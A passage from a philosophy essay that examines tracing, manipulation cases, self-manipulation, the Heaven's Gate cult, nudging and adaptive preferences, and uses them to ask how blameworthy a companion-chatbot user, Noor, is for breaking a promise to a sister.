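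Shabo therefore suggests that foreseeability is necessary only when the history of a bad outcome includes a "pivotal time". At a pivotal time, someone does the kind of thing that carries a recognizable risk of leaving them no reasonable chance to avoid the outcome. Drinking before a drive home is an example, so the driver with the spiked tea is still excused. Greg's story has no pivotal time, since he could have changed course on many different days.

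This tentative proposal has the awkward result that people who change slowly would lose an excuse open to people who change through a single act, even though slow changes are harder to notice. Shabo softens this by requiring that the person have at least some general awareness of the trait they are developing, and by allowing that Greg may deserve less blame than if he had foreseen the result. The argument seems to support at most this qualified claim, because ignoring a classmate's hurt feelings is a small fault, and it isn't obvious that many small faults add up to blame for six lost jobs.

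### Doing without tracing

Some philosophers think Vargas's problem should lead us to drop tracing altogether. King argues for this in *Traction without Tracing* (2014). Murray explains the argument in *The Place of the Trace* with a hiker who throws a large rock off a cliff. The throw is reckless if the hiker knows the rock might hit someone, and negligent if the hiker doesn't realise this but should. King treats every supposed tracing case as one or the other. A reckless drinker knowingly runs a risk, and we can blame him for that without tracing. A negligent drinker was never aware of the risk, so there is no informed choice to trace back to. If we go back to an earlier moment when he should have been paying attention, he was negligent then too, and so on without end.

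Another way to do without tracing is to treat the whole evening as one action extended over time. If someone plans to drive to a bar, drink and drive home, the drive home is part of something he set out to do while sober. This approach fits a planned evening better than it fits Jeff's life, since his plan at 15 did not include dismissing staff.

Murray replies that there is more than one kind of negligence, and that responsibility for one of them requires tracing. The hard cases include a ship's captain who daydreams on a familiar route and hits the rocks. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, which defends a new tracing view, considers people who promise to pick something up from the store and forget. Noor's broken promise would be like this if Noor had simply lost track of the time. King's position also has a drawback, because King had argued in an earlier paper that negligent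 people are probably not responsible for the harm they cause. Anyone who accepts both arguments has in effect chosen Vargas's third option.

Khoury's *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences* (2012) defends theories on which responsibility depends entirely on a person's state of mind when they act. In one example, Ernie knowingly takes a pill that will make him feel wonderful for a couple of hours and then put him to sleep. He drives anyway, unreasonably thinking he can get home before he falls asleep, and his car runs over a child while he is asleep at the wheel. The same thing happens to Bert, except that someone slipped the pill into his drink without his knowledge. Khoury holds that Bert isn't to blame for anything. Ernie is to blame only for setting off in the car, not for the child's death, but he is exactly as blameworthy as we first thought. Khoury treats the death as evidence of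 how careless Ernie was, not as something that adds to his guilt. Khoury also thinks that a gunman who misses only because a bird flies into the path of the bullet is as blameworthy as if he had killed his victim.

Agule goes further and argues that tracing gives the wrong answer in some cases. A patient needs an operation and knows that people coming round from the anaesthetic often behave badly. The patient wakes up, still heavily drugged, and insults the nurses. All three conditions for tracing hold, yet it would be unfair to blame the patient for having a necessary operation or for the effects of the drugs. Agule calls cases like this "Odysseus cases", after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. Defenders of tracing could restrict it to people who were at fault for losing control, but it is unclear what tracing would then add. Those people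 are already to blame for the earlier fault, and its foreseeable results can already increase their blame. Agule accepts that the patient may still owe the nurses an apology.

Tiffany also objects that tracing assigns too much blame. What Jeff did at 15 was vain and foolish, but what he does to the employees is cruel, and tracing makes him blameworthy for the cruelty because of the earlier foolish choice. Tiffany finds the same fault in Canadian criminal law. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a rule that could make people guilty of assault if they had chosen to take an intoxicant, even when nobody could have foreseen that they would lose control of themselves. The replacement rule requires courts to consider whether the risk of losing control and harming someone was foreseeable. Tiffany thinks this is fairer, but objects that courts can still convict a careless drinker of an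 offence that requires intent. Tiffany would prefer a separate offence of dangerous intoxication, with any assault treated as harm caused by the intoxication.

*In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) argues that neither King nor Khoury has shown tracing to be unnecessary. Khoury's conclusion depends on the claim that nobody is ever responsible for the consequences of what they do, which many people will find harder to believe than anything in the tracing principle. Agule's example of the patient is a more serious problem because it requires no such claim. It suggests that tracing needs a fourth condition, that the earlier choice was itself a fault, even if the principle then becomes little more than a convenient way of finding that fault.

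### Noor's broken promise

We may not need tracing to explain Noor's responsibility, for the same reason we may not need it for Jeff's. If Noor would have stopped chatting for a sister in tears at the door, Noor probably had enough control that evening to be directly responsible for breaking the promise. Tracing matters only if Noor could not break off a conversation once it had begun.

If that was so, the broken promise, like Jeff's dismissals, has more and less specific descriptions:

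1. Noor breaks this promise to this sister on this evening to stay with the chatbot.
2. Noor breaks a serious promise to someone close in order to stay with the chatbot.
3. Noor lets people down in some way because of the chatbot.

To fill in the story, suppose that newspapers began to report in the sixth month that some users of companion chatbots were neglecting their families, and that Noor made the promise in the eighth. (How much real users can foresee depends on evidence about real products.)

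| Description | Foreseeable at sign-up? | After a month? | After public warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This promise, this sister, this evening | No | No | Not until Noor makes the promise |
| 2. A serious promise to someone close | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes, as a risk, if Noor saw the reports or should have |
| 3. Letting people down in some way | Only as with any new hobby | Yes, as a risk | Yes |

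At sign-up, Noor could foresee the later wrong only in the most general terms, as letting somebody down because of the chatbot. That counts for little, because anyone who takes up running or joins a choir can foresee the same. If, after a month, Noor was spending two more evenings a month with the chatbot instead of friends, that was some evidence of what would follow. But seeing friends a little less often wrongs nobody and is a poor guide to whether someone will break a serious promise. The newspaper reports would matter more, because they would connect the product with the kind of wrong Noor later did.

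The best moment to trace back to is probably much later than any of these. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss a man who comes home from a football game after a few beers, tosses his small niece in the air as he always does, and drops her. They trace his responsibility to the throw rather than the beers, because when he threw her he could foresee that he might drop her. Noor's equivalent might be opening the app an hour before the promise fell due, knowing from months of experience how hard it would be to stop. By then, the outcome was foreseeable even under its most specific description. The theories without tracing would imply much the same, because opening the app at that point was careless in itself.

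They differ more about sign-up. Suppose Noor had foreseen some risk to family life but had good reason to subscribe anyway, being lonely and out of practice at conversation. Under the three conditions, Noor would then be blameworthy for the broken promise. Agule would treat Noor like the patient, as someone who owes the sister an apology but did nothing wrong by subscribing. Agule's judgement seems fairer.

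Noor's gradual change resembles Greg's more than Jeff's, so Shabo's account might allow blame to build up over the months. But Greg was unkind to his classmates almost from the start, so he had a reason to change at every stage. Noor's first months with the chatbot hurt nobody, so blame could start to build up only once Noor was ignoring a reason to change, such as a string of unanswered messages from the sister.

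### Risks that only the developer could know

The third condition concerns what the particular person knew or should have known. Suppose the company's own tests had shown that one design feature led many lonely users to drop their friends within six months, and the company disclosed neither the feature nor the finding. Noor could not have considered this at sign-up or at any later renewal. If that feature is why the chatbot was so hard to leave, Noor was in much the same position as the driver with the spiked tea.

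The case of Cindy Talock, which Tiffany takes from the Canadian courts, is a closer comparison. Talock drank three cups of vodka punch over four hours at a party, not knowing that it also contained a date-rape drug. She lost control of her actions and tried to drive home. She knew that she was drinking alcohol and accepted its ordinary risks, but those didn't include the effects of the drug. Noor likewise knew that the app might be absorbing and can be held responsible for what resulted from that, but tracing doesn't extend this responsibility to results that depended on the hidden feature.

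Courts have drawn a similar line for medicines. Agule describes a Minnesota case in which a hit-and-run driver said a prescribed drug had incapacitated him. The state's Supreme Court held that he would have a defence if the drug had made him temporarily insane and he had neither known nor had good reason to know that it might.

The qualification about having good reason to know applies to people like John, who threw away the treadmill's operating booklet without reading it. Fischer and Tognazzini take a similar view of Paulina, a mother who takes her small son to a park in Florida without thinking about alligators. When one attacks him, she freezes. They doubt that she is to blame for freezing, but if she is, they would trace the blame to her failure to learn about the local wildlife. Similarly, a user who never looks at well-publicized warnings may be at fault for not knowing what is in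 them. But Paulina could have learned about alligators from any guidebook, whereas Noor could not have read the results of tests that the company had not published.

This doesn't excuse Noor if Noor had control on the evening itself. People can know they are breaking a promise to get something without knowing why they want it. The hidden finding weakens only the argument that an earlier choice makes Noor responsible despite a lack of control that evening. If the company published its results in the seventh month, Noor's later renewals would be better informed and the third condition would be easier to meet. But by then Noor might have less control over whether to renew, just as Khoury's driver has less control by the fifth drink.

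## Responsibility after values have changed

We need tracing only if Noor lacked control when the promise fell due. Suppose instead that Noor was in full control that evening, remembered the promise, thought about how the sister would feel, and stayed with the chatbot because its company now mattered more. Noor then seems directly responsible. But Noor would have rejected the preference behind that decision eight months earlier, and a firm's product helped produce it. Noor might therefore object that it is unfair to blame people for acting on values that someone else gave them.

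Harry Frankfurt thought that the origin of a person's values makes no difference to responsibility. If someone acts on a desire he is wholeheartedly behind, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Alfred Mele's *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, 2025). Frankfurt's only other condition was that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology, since otherwise it would not really be theirs. Philosophers call this view internalism, because it makes responsibility depend on a person's internal condition at the time of acting. Externalists such as Mele think that two people in exactly the same condition can differ in responsibility because of how they came to be in it.

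Internalism matches much of everyday life. People rarely look into how a bully became a bully before they resent the bullying.

### Values replaced overnight

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Mele's best-known challenge to Frankfurt, which compares two killers. Chuck used to enjoy torturing animals but had some qualms about it. He freely set out to get rid of the qualms, succeeded, and now kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth when she goes to bed. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She is surprised to wake up wanting to kill a neighbour. When she thinks it over, she finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and she kills the neighbour that afternoon.

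Chuck and Sally have much the same motives and ability to reason about them. If Frankfurt is right, they are equally responsible, yet many people would blame only Chuck. The reaction doesn't depend on the horror of murder. In *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, Matheson (2018) discusses Beth, a philosopher with a life outside work, whose dean has her brainwashed into sharing a colleague's devotion to the job. Giving Beth credit for her first long day at the office seems as odd as blaming Sally.

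Internalists have several replies. Michael McKenna points out that some new parents and religious converts report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. The comparison gives Frankfurt only limited support, because a new father usually keeps most of his old values and can use them to judge the new ones, while Sally has none of her relevant old values left. McKenna has also suggested that Sally and Chuck are equally responsible for the killing, but that Chuck is also responsible for making himself a killer. De Marco and Cyr report that others think people in Sally's position are responsible to a lesser degree.

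People may also misread such stories. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, asked ordinary people about manipulation cases and analysed which features influenced their answers. The more they thought the manipulation had damaged the person's capacities, by corrupting the information the person relied on or by leaving the person's new attitudes at odds with a deeper self, the more they tended to call the person unfree. If the same is true of Sally's story, some readers may excuse her because they imagine, contrary to the story, that the kind Sally still exists beneath her new values. That would weaken the case against Frankfurt, though it wouldn't show that he was right.

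### Mele's four-part condition

Mele turns his verdict on cases like Sally's into a condition, which he first published in a 2019 book. Mele holds that a person is not morally responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years beforehand, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which the person did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values so that the act became attractive.
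4. Because of the change, either the person can refrain only thanks to implanted values that are radically unlike the old ones, or the new values leave the person unable to do otherwise in the way Martin Luther meant when he said he could do no other.

The first part limits the condition to real reversals. It would not cover someone with a bad temper whom a manipulator made slightly angrier.

The second part requires that the person's old values were in some sense an achievement. Mele finds the examples most powerful when manipulators undo someone's hard work to become kind. Small children do not meet this part, because they have no long-standing values to answer for. Mele describes Mike, a little rascal who receives a nice child's values overnight and treats a playmate kindly the next morning. The condition does not apply to Mike, but Mele still doubts that the boy deserves any credit. So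 a person can fail to meet the condition and still not be responsible.

The fourth part allows that Sally may be able to stop herself. Perhaps she would call off the killing if she thought the police would catch her. But Chuck gave her that caution along with everything else, so it can't return her to her old standards. The alternative is that she has the kind of inability attributed to Luther. Someone with this inability reasons well but sees so clearly what to do that they can't seriously consider anything else, which is different from being compelled.

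The third part is the most restrictive and matters most for self-altering choices. Suppose Sally had asked for the procedure out of curiosity about Chuck's life, knowing what it would do. Mele's condition would no longer exempt her from responsibility, and by the tracing principle she would be responsible for what followed. Now suppose she had agreed only to a course in assertiveness and had woken up with Chuck's values. The condition does not specify how much a person must know about a change to consent to it, so it does not settle whether she consented to the manipulation.

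It also does not cover slow change. If the psychologists had replaced one of Sally's values each month for a year, she would have had eleven chances to notice and object, which is some reason to hold her responsible. But, like Noor, she would have judged each change by values that earlier changes had already altered.

The condition also does not cover changes that happened long ago. Ten years after her operation, Sally may have examined her new values many times and kept them. Some philosophers think a person in this position can become responsible for later acts, but it is hard to say how many years that takes.

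Noor does not meet the condition. Someone who cares about a sister can still sometimes want to stay in and let her down. The change took eight months, Noor signed up for the product, and Noor presumably still has enough of the old affection to feel some desire to go out. But Mike doesn't meet the condition either, so failing to meet it is not enough to show that Noor is fully responsible.

### Bypassing in ordinary life

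The psychologists changed Sally's attitudes by bypassing, which means they used a route that avoided her capacity to assess and revise them. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) explains why it would excuse far too much to say that nobody is responsible for acting on an attitude acquired this way. Marketing, product design and "nudges" (small changes to how a choice is presented) may all work partly by bypassing. Even indigestion can affect a decision by distracting someone at the wrong moment.

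De Marco illustrates the point with another of Mele's characters, Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages at Carl that give him an urge to snack about once a day. The urges are only moderately strong, and Carl can always resist them, but he gives in about one time in twenty. His responsibility for eating a biscuit hardly seems to depend on whether the urge came from the messages or from ordinary hunger.

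Most real cases lie between Carl's and Sally's. De Marco suggests that responsibility can shrink by degrees, depending on how many attitudes changed and by how much, how central they were to the person's values, and how much opportunity the person had to evaluate them or act otherwise. This seems better than looking for a single point at which an influence begins to excuse the person, but it is hard to apply because nobody can measure these factors precisely.

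De Marco also considers a man who receives weak radio signals all his life from a machine that nobody controls. Each signal changes his thinking only slightly, and De Marco doubts that such signals would free him from responsibility for a murder. But the machine sends its signals at random, so there is little reason to expect their effects to add up, whereas a product can push its users in the same direction every day. Eight months of small pushes could move Noor as far as one large one, even if no single push would have excused anything.

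Matheson objects that philosophers who add a "no bypassing" requirement do so only to get the verdict they want about people like Beth. This objection is somewhat persuasive against an absolute version of the requirement, which would also excuse Carl. It is less persuasive against the graded version, because people who could examine a change as it happened had a chance to stop it, and that is a reason to care about bypassing that doesn't depend on the verdict about Beth.

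De Marco and Cyr describe a case that counts against the view, held by some philosophers, that Sally is excused because the manipulators made her an instrument of their plans. In this case, an electromagnetic storm passes over Natalie's house and changes her exactly as the psychologists changed Sally. If Natalie is not to blame for the killing that follows, the excuse doesn't require a manipulator. By the same reasoning, whether Noor is excused does not depend on whether the company intended to change her or did so through an accident of design, though the company's intentions do bear on its own responsibility.

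### Tracy and the machine

In all these cases, the change comes from outside. Someone who deliberately changes themselves seems to have no such excuse. Suppose Jill takes a pill that she knows will make her arms flail a minute later, and walks into a china shop. She has no control when she smashes the china, but most people would hold her fully responsible. In *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Matheson (2023) describes what he calls the standard account, on which people who freely and knowingly manipulate themselves remain fully responsible for the results. He rejects it because of the following case.

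At 25, Tracy is a nasty young neuroscientist who is furious that George got a job she had expected. She plans to kill him later, when he has more to lose. In case she changes her mind, she builds a machine that, in fifty years, will give her an irresistible desire to kill him if she hasn't already. She then erases her memory of the machine, and accidentally erases her grudge as well. Over the next ten years, the influence of some kind people makes her kind too. She meets George again, marries him and has children. Harming him becomes unthinkable to her. When she is 75, the machine switches on, and she kills him.

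The tracing principle applies to Tracy even more clearly than to a drunk driver, since she both foresaw and intended the death. Philosophers who see self-manipulation as one long action also hold her responsible. If a commando's bomb destroys a bridge fifty years after he planted it, he has still blown up the bridge. Matheson agrees that Tracy at 25 is fully responsible for the killing, but denies that Tracy at 75 is. Jill did not change in the minute after she took the pill, whereas Tracy has lost every attitude behind the plan. Yet Tracy at 75 seems more responsible than Tony, an equally kind man whom strangers have manipulated into killing.

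The main theories of personal identity don't support one possible defense of the standard account, which is that this isn't self-manipulation because the old woman is a different person from the young one. On a biological theory, Tracy is the same person because she is the same living animal. On a psychological theory, identity depends on a chain of memories, intentions and other connections from each day to the next. A person can change completely over fifty years without breaking the chain if the change is gradual. Besides, if she were someone else, she would be in the same position as Tony, and it would be hard to explain why she seems more responsible than he does.

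Matheson says instead that the two Tracys are "practically distinct". They are one person, but they have so little in common that the young Tracy would seem like a stranger to the old one. The distinction is useful because literal identity is all or nothing. Khoury and Matheson (2018) point out in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* that someone can remain literally the same person without keeping any of the psychological features that distinguish them from others. They conclude that identity alone cannot keep a person as blameworthy as they were on the day of the offence.

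### Blame can lapse while repair is still due

Matheson concludes that Tracy at 75 is not a fitting target of blame but still has a duty of repair. He argues that resentment is a response to what an act shows about the person who did it, since the intentions and values behind an act are what make it an insult or a threat. Tracy at 75 no longer has such values, so resenting her would be a mistake, much like fearing a bear that had lost its teeth and claws.

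Duties can outlast the attitudes that led to them. A man who borrowed money when he was reckless still owes it after he becomes careful. Tracy no longer has a duty to reform, because she has already changed, but she has never told anyone what she now thinks of what she did. Matheson therefore thinks she still owes an apology. Some philosophers object that an apology expresses guilt, and that nobody can owe an expression of guilt they would be mistaken to feel. Matheson answers that guilt can be admirable even if it isn't strictly accurate, as it may be for a lorry driver who kills a pedestrian through no fault of their own.

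The lorry driver case makes it easier to accept that someone can owe an apology without being to blame. But if causing a death is enough to owe an apology, then Tony owes one too, and owing an apology no longer distinguishes Tracy from him. The difference must be in why they owe it, since Tracy's duty comes from a wrong she committed at 25, and Tony never did anything wrong.

Randolph Clarke argues in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* that blameworthiness is permanent. According to Clarke, someone who is guilty of a particular theft can never truthfully say "I was guilty of it, but I no longer am". Being guilty implies being to blame, which implies being worthy of blame, so the thief remains blameworthy however much they improve. Clarke also asks how we could forgive a reformed thief if there were no longer anything to blame the thief for.

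Clarke was replying to Matheson's *Blameworthiness Is Terminable* (2024), which distinguishes having been blameworthy from still being blameworthy. It will always be true that the thief was blameworthy at the time of the theft, but it doesn't follow that the thief is blameworthy now, just as someone who was once a good dancer may not be one today. The distinction works better for blame than for guilt, because "no longer guilty" sounds wrong. But the permanence of guilt may show only that the record of the offence is permanent. Clarke needs the further claim that it remains fitting to hold the offence against the person, and defends it by imagining an acquaintance who has never confronted the reformed thief and still means to. That seems reasonable a year after the theft, but less so after fifty years, when the thief would agree with all of the criticism.

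Tracy's case differs from Noor's because Tracy kills against her new values, out of an irresistible desire unrelated to them, whereas Noor breaks the promise because of the new values, which are exactly what the sister would resent. Matheson's argument therefore does not protect Noor from blame now. It would become relevant if Noor gave up the chatbot and, some years later, could hardly understand the old attachment. By then the sister's resentment might no longer be fitting, but Noor would still owe her an apology if she had not yet received one.

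### Gradual change in the Heaven's Gate cult

*Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) discusses a real group whose members changed radically without anything like Tracy's machine or Sally's operation, which are both imaginary. In 1994 and 1995, several men in the Heaven's Gate cult chose to be castrated. They believed they had to give up human desires before a spaceship could take them to heaven. They were so eager that they tossed a coin to see who would go first. The first operation went badly, so the group stopped until it found doctors willing to help. A psychiatrist who examined one member found no psychosis and judged his wish to be authentic and long-standing.

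The process that led to this was slow, and members could resist it. The group gave them matching clothes and new names, and a partner supervised their phone calls and trips outside. A notebook specified how large to make pancakes and how to twist spaghetti on a fork. Many members left, some with money from the group to go home, and their departure increased the pressure on those who stayed.

Metz calls the result a "reverse agential education". Children gradually learn to see themselves as people who make decisions and answer for them, and these members learned to stop seeing themselves that way. They lost confidence in their ability to decide and came to think they shouldn't have separate wishes at all. Beth, by contrast, has new values but still sees herself as someone who can make up her own mind.

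The case is awkward for Frankfurt. The men had no reservations about what they wanted, and they also wanted not to have desires of their own that might conflict with it. They seem to pass his test because they had given up the independence they would have needed to have reservations. Mele's condition doesn't cover them, because they changed slowly.

Metz argues that people who have completely unlearned their agency are exempt from responsibility, which is different from being excused. A driver is excused for hitting your car if another car pushed theirs into yours, whereas a small child is exempt because the usual moral demands do not apply to small children. The exemption can be temporary, since people can relearn what they lost. It can also be partial, as in Metz's example of someone who no longer feels able to make financial decisions but still makes medical ones.

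This account depends on the claim that believing oneself competent is part of being competent, which may be too strong. A nervous student who is sure of failing an exam can still know the answers. The testimony of former members that Metz relies on supports a weaker conclusion, that people who have spent years deferring to a group may become much worse at questioning its orders. This could greatly reduce their responsibility without removing it.

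Members joined voluntarily, but Metz does not think this makes them responsible for losing their agency. Someone who knowingly chose to unlearn their agency would be responsible for that choice, but people who went to a public meeting about UFOs could not reasonably have foreseen castration or the group suicide in which 39 members died. Metz also says that the damage was forced on them, which is harder to reconcile with members being free to leave. The lack of foresight is the better argument, and it is consistent with the tracing principle.

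The cult's leader, Marshall Applewhite, is a closer real-life match for Tracy, since he was castrated too. He may have despised his own sexual urges and chosen freely, or the system he had created to control others may have come to control him as well. Metz thinks he would be responsible either way, in the second case because he was negligent to live inside a dangerous system he had built. If Matheson is right, Applewhite's blameworthiness would also depend on how far he still shared the values he had when he built the system.

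### What the theories imply about Noor

The theories give different answers about Noor partly because they look at different parts of the story.

| View | Verdict on Noor's broken promise | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Fully responsible, because Noor acts wholeheartedly | Serious reservations about the preference that evening |
| Mele | No excuse under the four-part condition, which leaves the verdict open | A sudden reversal of values without consent |
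| De Marco | Responsible, but perhaps less than fully | Evidence of how much of the change Noor could have assessed |
| Matheson | Open to blame now, and owes an apology | A later change of values, which could end the blame but not the debt |
| Metz | Responsible, if Noor still feels able to decide things | Months of learning to defer to the chatbot |

Frankfurt and De Marco disagree about the part of the change that the product caused. Suppose Noor came to prefer the chatbot partly because it was patient and funny, and partly because of an unnoticed design feature. Noor could think about the chatbot's patience and humor and decide how much they should count, but had no such opportunity with the design feature. Frankfurt would ignore this difference as long as Noor approved of the resulting preference. Under De Marco's approach, the unnoticed feature could reduce Noor's blame by an amount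 that depends on how much of the change it caused.

De Marco's approach seems more plausible, but the reduction in blame is probably small because Noor still had some of the old values and could see that the sister was waiting. Noor's own choices increase the blame. Signing up for conversation practice adds little, since it was not a choice to care less about a sister. Continuing to subscribe after noticing the change adds more.

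Any doubts Noor had about the chatbot could either reduce or increase Noor's responsibility. On Frankfurt's view, they might mean that Noor did not fully identify with the preference and so was less responsible for acting on it. But they would also show that Noor could still examine the preference and find fault with it, which on De Marco's view is a reason to hold Noor more responsible. The sister would probably side with De Marco, since most people find it worse when someone lets them down despite having had second thoughts.

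## Whether later approval makes a changed preference one's own

After eight months, Noor approves of preferring the chatbot to friends. If this approval makes the preference Noor's own, it is harder to complain that somebody else put it there. Whether it does is a question about autonomy, or how far people govern their own lives. Pettigrew describes autonomy as self-authorship and notes that Kant held an extreme view of it, which required a preference to arise from the will alone, with no outside cause. Hardly any preference meets that standard. Later philosophers have set weaker requirements, and many hold that a preference with outside causes is still a person's own if the person endorses it.

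### Approval and history

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compared drug addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain instead of the craving. In a passage quoted in the Pomona College notes, Frankfurt says this addict can claim that "a force other than his own" makes him take the drug. The willing addict wants to act on the craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would act on the craving in any case. But Frankfurt held him responsible for taking the drug, since he had made the desire his own by approving of it.

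Many people hesitate to call the willing addict autonomous, partly because the drug may have produced the approval as well as the craving. Gerald Dworkin's account addresses such cases with a condition he calls procedural independence. As Vice (1999) explains in *Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin requires people to identify with their desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence adds that nothing has influenced that reflection in a way that makes its result alien to them. A hypnotist's subject who is delighted with whatever the hypnotist suggested would fail this condition, but it is hard to apply without a way to tell which influences make a result alien. Vice argues that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions without being autonomous.

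John Christman made the history of a desire central. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions he proposed, which come to roughly this:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. The lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The person's reflection was at least minimally rational.

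Members of Heaven's Gate probably don't meet the second condition, because the group's routines weakened their habit of questioning things. Most parents seem to meet all three, since few would resist their growing love for a baby if they noticed it.

In his later book *The Politics of Persons*, Christman asked whether sustained reflection would leave a person alienated from their way of life. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that this test does not require people to be able to revise their commitments. A mother who could not stop loving her son if she tried can therefore still be autonomous. This seems right, and it is an advantage over any theory that equates autonomy with keeping one's options open.

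But reflecting on how a desire developed takes knowledge that people often lack. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the objection that his kind of theory expects more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Noor may attribute the new preference to the chatbot's patience when it came mostly from a design feature Noor didn't notice. A defender can sensibly ask what Noor would think if someone explained the feature, but the test then depends on a guess about a conversation that never took place.

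### Which self has to approve

Because a person's endorsement of a preference can change along with the preference, Pettigrew asks when the person must endorse it for it to count as autonomous. If they must endorse it while they have it, the contented addict's preference counts. If they must endorse it earlier, many devoted parents' preferences don't count, because before the child arrived they did not endorse caring more about a child than about their friends and work. Requiring endorsement at both times excludes the same parents, and accepting it at either time includes the addict again.

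Christman's conditions do not fully avoid this problem. In the first month, Noor might well have resisted a growing preference for the chatbot if a friend had pointed it out. By the sixth month, Noor might have heard the same thing from the friend and not minded. Whether Noor "would have resisted" therefore depends on which month we pick. The condition works better when most of a person's other values stay the same.

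Pettigrew offers no solution, but he thinks the problem counts against theories that assume a single, constant self who directs a whole life. A more modest response is to treat approval as evidence that a preference is one's own, and to ask how well that approval lasts when circumstances change. A contented addict may stop approving after a month without the drug, whereas a parent is usually just as devoted after a month away from a child. If an addict still approved after a year of sobriety and a frank talk with a doctor, it would be much harder to deny that the preference was the addict's own.

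### When an influence creates its own approval

Under Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, a "nudge" is acceptable if the people it influences judge themselves better off for it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, specifies that this is the judgement they would make after the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. They must also be glad of the nudge itself, as well as the choice it led to, so the test protects people who would rather make their own mistakes.

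The test works well when people know what they want and need help getting it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes a man with heart disease who wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is grateful for his doctor's text messages. The test works less well when the nudge itself produces the preference. In another of Sunstein's examples, an employer automatically enrols a woman in a cheap health plan with limited cover, which she likes and has no interest in changing. Had the employer enrolled her in the expensive plan, she would have liked that one just as much. Sunstein says the test can still rule out a plan she would dislike, but it gives no reason to choose between two she would like equally. He also notes a darker possibility, recalling the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother.

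Pettigrew uses a more ordinary kind of love to show how the test can fail. A man is firmly opposed to adopting a child. His government wants more people to adopt, and uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him until he agrees. Within months he loves the child more than anything. When officials reveal what they did, he says he is glad, because otherwise he would never have had this child. The campaign passes the test, although it looks like a clear violation of his autonomy.

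His gladness is sincere, but it is poor evidence that the campaign respected him. Suppose 96 of every 100 adoptive parents end up glad, whether they thought the decision over calmly or gave in to pressure. Knowing that a parent is glad then doesn't help us work out which happened. Approval is good evidence only if the person would probably not have approved if something had gone wrong, and love for a child makes approval likely either way.

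Asking the man beforehand as well as afterwards fixes his case, because he would have objected to the campaign. But Pettigrew shows that asking twice can still give the wrong answer. In his example, a woman values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If she adopts, she will value almost everything less, with her life as a parent at 12 and the childless alternative at 8. She prefers parenthood before and after, so a nudge towards it passes both tests. Yet if the numbers share one scale, the nudge takes her from a life she could have valued at 120 to one she values at 12, when staying childless would have left her with only slight regret.

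To solve this, Pettigrew proposes asking the question at both times using his weighted average of a person's values, which blocks the nudge in this case. However, with three-quarters of the weight on the present self, the method approves of nudging someone who mildly prefers a childless life but would come to love parenthood enormously. A nudger can therefore still steer the result, as a company could in Noor's case.

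Elizabeth Harman criticises the same reasoning when people apply it to themselves. In Pettigrew's version of one of her cases, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad she had that particular child. Deborah would be right to think "I'll be glad I did it", but this is a bad reason not to wait.

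Pettigrew considers people who have never settled how much weight to give their future selves. If a nudge leads such a person to become a parent, and they later approve of their new ends and of how they came to have them, he thinks the nudge has not violated their autonomy as Dworkin understands it. He still objects to the nudge, because a government, or another actor with great power over people's lives, should not be shaping their ends. He compares it to party propaganda in schools. Pettigrew may concede too much about autonomy, because Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence could still exclude approval that the nudge itself produced. But he is right to separate whether a preference is someone's own from whether it was wrong to induce it, since a person who induced a preference by trickery would have done wrong even if it later became the other person's own.

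Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people may be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that direct measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Relying on those measures would be a large concession for anyone who liked the test because it left the judgement to the people affected.

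### Sour grapes

People can also come to approve of their situation when nobody has set out to influence them. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has unknowingly adjusted what they want to what they can get. Elster distinguished this from deliberately accepting one's limits. Unlike the fox, a violinist who injures a hand and sets out to enjoy teaching knows what she has lost and why she is changing.

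Adaptive preferences are a problem for the "as judged by themselves" test for much the same reason as the covert campaign. In both cases, the influence produces the approval that is supposed to justify it. If a society offers women few roles, many women may approve of the ones it offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Barnes argues that people build their picture of themselves from whatever their culture makes available, so a woman can easily come to see herself as a dutiful, submissive wife.

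A preference isn't always suspect because it suits a person's circumstances. Someone who lives happily with a disability may have learned what a good life with it is like. A fairer check is whether the preference lasts when the options improve. If the fox in the fable still leaves the grapes alone once he can reach them, he may never have liked grapes. Noor was lonely after moving to a new city, so some of Noor's approval of the chatbot may be approval of the only company that was easy to find. We would learn more about this from how Noor responds to a friend's invitation than from asking Noor again.

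### Five minutes online

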